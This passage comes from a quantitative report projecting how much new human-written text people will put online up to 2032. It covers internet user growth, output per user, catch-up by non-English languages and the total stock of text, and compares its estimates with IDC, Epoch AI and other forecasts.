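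How long such growth could last depends on how far these languages have to catch up, and estimates of their current share differ widely. OBDILCI lists ten languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, whose speakers make up 36 percent of internet users. It estimates that these languages account for 34 percent of content, whereas W3Techs finds them on less than 8 percent of websites. The table treats both percentages as shares of text and shows what would happen if these users produced as much text per person as everyone else.

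| | W3Techs' shares | OBDILCI's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Text per user, relative to speakers of other languages | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Increase in all text after full catch-up | 43% | 2% |
| Extra growth a year if it takes 20 years | 1.8 points | 0.1 points |

If OBDILCI is right, these languages already have a great deal of text, but catching up would add little to its growth. If W3Techs is right, they have much more catching up to do, but finishing within 20 years would be quick. Doubling text per user in ten years, relative to other languages, would add about 0.8 points a year. India's programmers made a similar relative gain on GitHub in six years, but they are unusually well educated.

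If a forecast already includes growth in the world's average output per user, adding this catching up would count it twice. But the estimate that human output per user changes by −5 to +5 percent a year relies heavily on English-language and Western data, so it may leave out some of this growth, perhaps up to one percentage point a year.

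## What slower adoption implies for new text up to 2032

Multiplying the number of internet users by the amount of text each writes gives a projection of new text up to 2032. It includes text that people write themselves or have a model edit, but not text that models generate.

### Inputs

Only the starting number of users comes mainly from measurement, and even that is partly modelled.

| Input | Value | Basis |
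|---|---|---|
| Internet users in 2026 | 6.3 billion | Measured in part: ITU estimate from surveys and models |
| Growth in users | 3% or 1.5% a year | Assumed |
| Change in output per user | −2%, 0 or +5% a year | Assumed, within an inferred range of −5% to +5% |
| Newcomer's weight | 1 or 0.3 | 1 assumed; 0.3 inferred from code, encyclopedia edits and domains |
| Public share | Constant | Assumed |
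| Text uploaded in 2024 | 340 trillion tokens | Inferred from platform statistics |
| All text uploaded by the end of 2024 | 3,100 trillion tokens | Inferred from the yearly amount and past user numbers |

If the number of internet users grows by 3 percent a year, a little below the recent pace, it will reach 7.5 billion in 2032, or 86 percent of the world's population. GSMA's *Appendix* forecasts that the number of mobile internet users will grow at a similar rate of 2.7 percent a year, from 4.7 billion in 2024 to 5.5 billion in 2030.

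If the number of internet users grew by 1.5 percent a year, only 6.9 billion people would be online by 2032, or 79 percent of the population. Growth would have to slow sharply for that to happen, and there are some early signs of this. Skai.gr's *Τεχνολογία* (2026), a Greek news report, says that about 160 million people started using mobile internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024. But 160 million is still growth of about 3.4 percent.

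### The flow of new text

With the flow of new text in 2026 set to 100, the flow in a later year is:

flow = 100 × [1 + w × (users in that year ÷ users in 2026 − 1)] × (1 + g)^(years since 2026)

Here w is the weight of people who come online after 2026, relative to the average user in 2026, and g is the yearly change in output per user, which is the same for newcomers and existing users. If the number of users grows by 3 percent a year, it will be 19.4 percent higher in 2032 than in 2026. With w at 0.3, the newcomers add 0.3 × 19.4, or 5.8 percent, to the flow of new text. If g is zero, the flow rises from 100 in 2026 to 106 in 2032.

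| Flow in 2032 (2026 = 100) | Users +3%, weight 1 | Users +1.5%, weight 1 | Users +3%, weight 0.3 | Users +1.5%, weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per user −2% a year | 106 | 97 | 94 | 91 |
| Output per user constant | 119 | 109 | 106 | 103 |
| Output per user +5% a year | 160 | 147 | 142 | 138 |

People would then put between 9 percent less and 60 percent more text online in 2032 than in 2026. If a sixth of that text is public, which is the rough guess used earlier, people would post about 60 trillion tokens of public text in 2026 and between 55 and 95 trillion in 2032.

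Even in the highest case, the flow grows by only 8 percent a year, less than half the roughly 17 percent estimated for 2005–2015. But slower adoption from now on explains little of the range. If the number of users kept growing by 5 percent a year, as it did from 2020 to 2025, there would be 8.4 billion users by 2032, or 97 percent of everyone alive, which is above the level the ITU considers universal. With constant output per user and a weight of 1, the flow would reach 134. If the number of users grew by 3 percent a year instead, the flow in 2032 would be 11 percent smaller, and at 1.5 percent a year it would be 18 percent smaller. With a weight of 0.3, these reductions would be only 4 and 7 percent.

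In the 1.5 percent columns, growth slows immediately. If growth instead fell evenly from 3 percent in the first year to 1.5 percent in the sixth, the flow in the constant case would reach 114 at full weight, halfway between 109 and 119.

### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time from a baseline of constant output per user, a weight of 1, user growth of 3 percent and a constant public share.

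| Input | Low and high value | Flow in 2032 at the high value compared with the low one |
|---|---|---|
| Output per user | −2% and +5% a year | 51% higher |
| Newcomer's weight | 0.3 and 1 | 13% higher |
| Growth in users | 1.5% and 3% a year | 9% higher |
| Public share (public text only) | −1% a year and constant | 6% higher |

Output per user matters most, mainly because its range is so wide. At a weight of 1, one percentage point of growth in output per user has the same effect as one point of growth in users, but the number of users is much better known. Even if user growth could be anywhere from 0.8 percent a year, which is population growth alone, to 3.5 percent, the flow would vary by only 17 percent. The range for output per user also leaves out the lowest rates that the evidence seems to allow. At the lowest of these, −5 percent a year, the flow would fall to 88 with user growth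 of 3 percent and a weight of 1.

At a weight of 0.3, existing users would need to write only about 0.5 percent more each year to make up for user growth of 1.5 percent instead of 3. Someone who writes 110 words a day would need to add about half a word to that daily total each year.

Output that falls by 2 percent a year at a weight of 1 gives the same result, 106, as constant output at a weight of 0.3. This is because, with 3 percent more users a year, the composition effect at a weight of 0.3 also lowers average output by about 2 percent a year. The range of −5 to +5 percent describes average output, so it already includes some of this effect. The results for falling output at a weight of 0.3 may therefore count part of the decline twice and be somewhat too low.

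Output per user may not change at a constant rate either. DataReportal counts 3.24 billion monthly users of AI tools such as ChatGPT in October 2026, 57 percent more than a year earlier, although it may count some people more than once. At that rate the count would pass the number of internet users within two years, so this growth must also slow. Most of the decline in writing per user could come before 2029 if people write less mainly because they have just started using chatbots, but the decline could continue into the 2030s if they hand over more of their writing to chatbots every year.

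### The stock

The stock calculation uses all text, public and private, and assumes that nothing disappears after 2024. If people upload 340 trillion tokens every year, the stock in 2032 is 3,100 + 8 × 340, or about 5,800 trillion. If the flow grows by 3 percent a year, it is 350 trillion in 2025 and 431 trillion in 2032. The eight years add 3,114 trillion tokens, which brings the stock to about 6,200 trillion.

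| Growth of the flow per year | Flow in 2032 (trillion tokens) | Stock in 2032 (trillion tokens) | Growth of the stock in 2025 | Growth of the stock in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 340 | 5,820 | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| 1.5% | 383 | 6,010 | 11.1% | 6.8% |
| 3% | 431 | 6,210 | 11.3% | 7.4% |
| 8% | 629 | 7,010 | 11.8% | 9.9% |

Saturation in internet adoption affects the yearly flow of new text long before it noticeably affects the total stock, because each year's text is small compared with everything uploaded earlier. In 2032 the flow is 46 percent smaller with no growth than with growth of 8 percent a year, but the stock is only 17 percent smaller. In the 3 percent case, half of the 2032 stock already existed in 2024, so later changes in adoption cannot affect that half. Even if the flow stops growing, the stock's growth rate does not drop below 5 percent until 2036, or below 3 percent until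 2050.

The stock of text in 2032 depends more on the starting flow of new text than on how fast that flow grows. With no growth, the low end of Villalobos and colleagues' range for the 2024 flow gives a stock of about 4,500 trillion tokens in 2032, and the high end gives 7,100 trillion. In their model, the midpoint flow of 340 trillion tokens a year corresponds to a 2024 stock of 3,900 trillion, well above their estimate of 3,100 trillion. A flow of 300 trillion fits that estimate better and, if it stays constant, gives a stock of 5,500 trillion in 2032.

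Deletion would lower the totals further. If 5 percent of the stock disappeared every year from 2025 on, adding a constant 340 trillion tokens a year would bring the stock to only about 4,350 trillion by 2032. The date when developers run out of new training text also depends on how fast their demand grows.

### Languages as parts of the total

These totals already include growth in languages other than English. Suppose English makes up 40 of the 100 units of new text in 2026 and grows by 1 percent a year, to about 42 in 2032. If the total reaches 119, text in other languages must grow from 60 to 77 units, or by 4.2 percent a year. If the total stays the same, faster growth in Hindi or Indonesian means slower growth in some other language.

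Adding a separate percentage point of growth a year for these languages would raise the total from 119 to 127, but it would count some growth twice. If the estimates of output per user miss growth outside the West, raising growth in output per user from 0 to 1 percent a year is a better correction, and it also gives 127.

The regions where new users live give some idea of which languages will grow. GSMA expects about 40 percent of new mobile internet subscribers between 2025 and 2030 to come from Asia Pacific, mainly India, Pakistan and Indonesia, and nearly a quarter from sub-Saharan Africa. Many of them will publish in English or French, if they publish at all.

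### Other forecasts

Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 give much higher growth rates, but for different quantities. The market research company IDC forecasts the "Global DataSphere", which IDC (2025) defines as all data that people and machines create, capture, copy and consume in a year. Larini (2026), in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, gives the forecast as 6.9 petabytes a second in 2025 and 17.1 in 2029, or growth of about 25 percent a year. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

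IDC expects heavier use and generative AI to keep the total amount of data growing even where the number of devices grows more slowly. This is the same reasoning as rejecting premise 4, applied to data of every kind. The forecast is almost no evidence about text, which is a tiny part of the total. At 4 bytes a token, the 340 trillion tokens of text that people upload in a year come to 1.4 petabytes, which equals about a fifth of a second of IDC's data for 2025. Larini adds that only a tenth of the data is original.

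The AI commentator Alan Thompson (2026) forecasts words rather than data. Thompson assumes that each of the world's 8.3 billion people keeps producing 16,000 words a day, while the output of AI models grows tenfold every year. On these assumptions, the models' daily output passes humanity's by June 2026. The constant human output resembles the middle case here, but about 13,000 of the 16,000 words are speech. The other 3,000 are a rough allowance for all writing, online or not, and are over 25 times the 110 words a day that an average internet user puts online. Thompson calls the tenfold growth a stylised projection. The AI total also includes text that models produce while reasoning, little of which anyone publishes, so it is a poor guide to how much AI text reaches the web.

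Epoch AI projects that the indexed web will grow by about 7 percent a year up to 2030. This is closer to the subject, but it describes the total amount of text rather than the amount added each year. With the starting figures used above and nothing deleted, for the total to grow by an average of 7 percent a year up to 2032, the amount added each year would have to shrink by about 4 percent a year. The two calculations are not strictly comparable, because the indexed web also loses pages and leaves out private text.

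### What to look for by 2030

The number of internet users in 2030 is 7.1 billion in the 3 percent case and 6.7 billion in the 1.5 percent case. The gap of 0.4 billion is only slightly larger than the ITU's revision of its 2024 figure, so a first estimate near 6.9 billion would not be enough to tell which case is right. Growth in a single year is an even weaker test. POTs and PANs relays a DataReportal figure of 5.1 percent for the year to October 2025, and a year later DataReportal reported 0.9 percent. From the total implied for October 2024 to the one for October 2026, growth averaged about 3.5 percent a year. The number of new mobile internet users is a second check. The faster case is more likely if that number is still around 150 million a year towards 2030, and the slower case is more likely if it has fallen to about 75 million.

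Output per user is harder to check, but Reddit's yearly posts are a partial guide. Reddit had 494 million posts in 2025. If users grow by 3 percent a year and posts follow the three cases for output per user, there will be about 520, 570 or 730 million in 2030. Reddit can also gain or lose popularity, and bots can post there, so its count would need to be compared with counts from sites in several countries and languages. Dead Internet Tracker, an anonymous website, already collects public time series on English Wikipedia's editors and Stack Overflow's questions, but Wikipedia and Stack Overflow have both declined for reasons specific to each site.

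The AI share of web pages is useful only with a count of pages. If the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate keeps rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, it will reach about 56 percent in August 2030. The number of pages without AI text will then be 16 percent higher than in 2026 if the total number of pages has doubled, or 42 percent lower if the total has stayed the same. Human writing could also seem to decline in crawls when it has only become harder to collect. Axios notes that some paywalled sites, whose articles people presumably write, block Common Crawl.

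How much newcomers write relative to existing users is easiest to test where newcomers make up a large share of users. The ITU estimates that the number of users in the least developed countries grew by about 7 percent in 2025. If that continues and existing users write as much as before, public text from those countries should grow by about 7 percent a year if newcomers write as much as existing users, and by about 2 percent if they write 30 percent as much. A survey could test this more directly by asking people when they first went online and how much they published in the past week.
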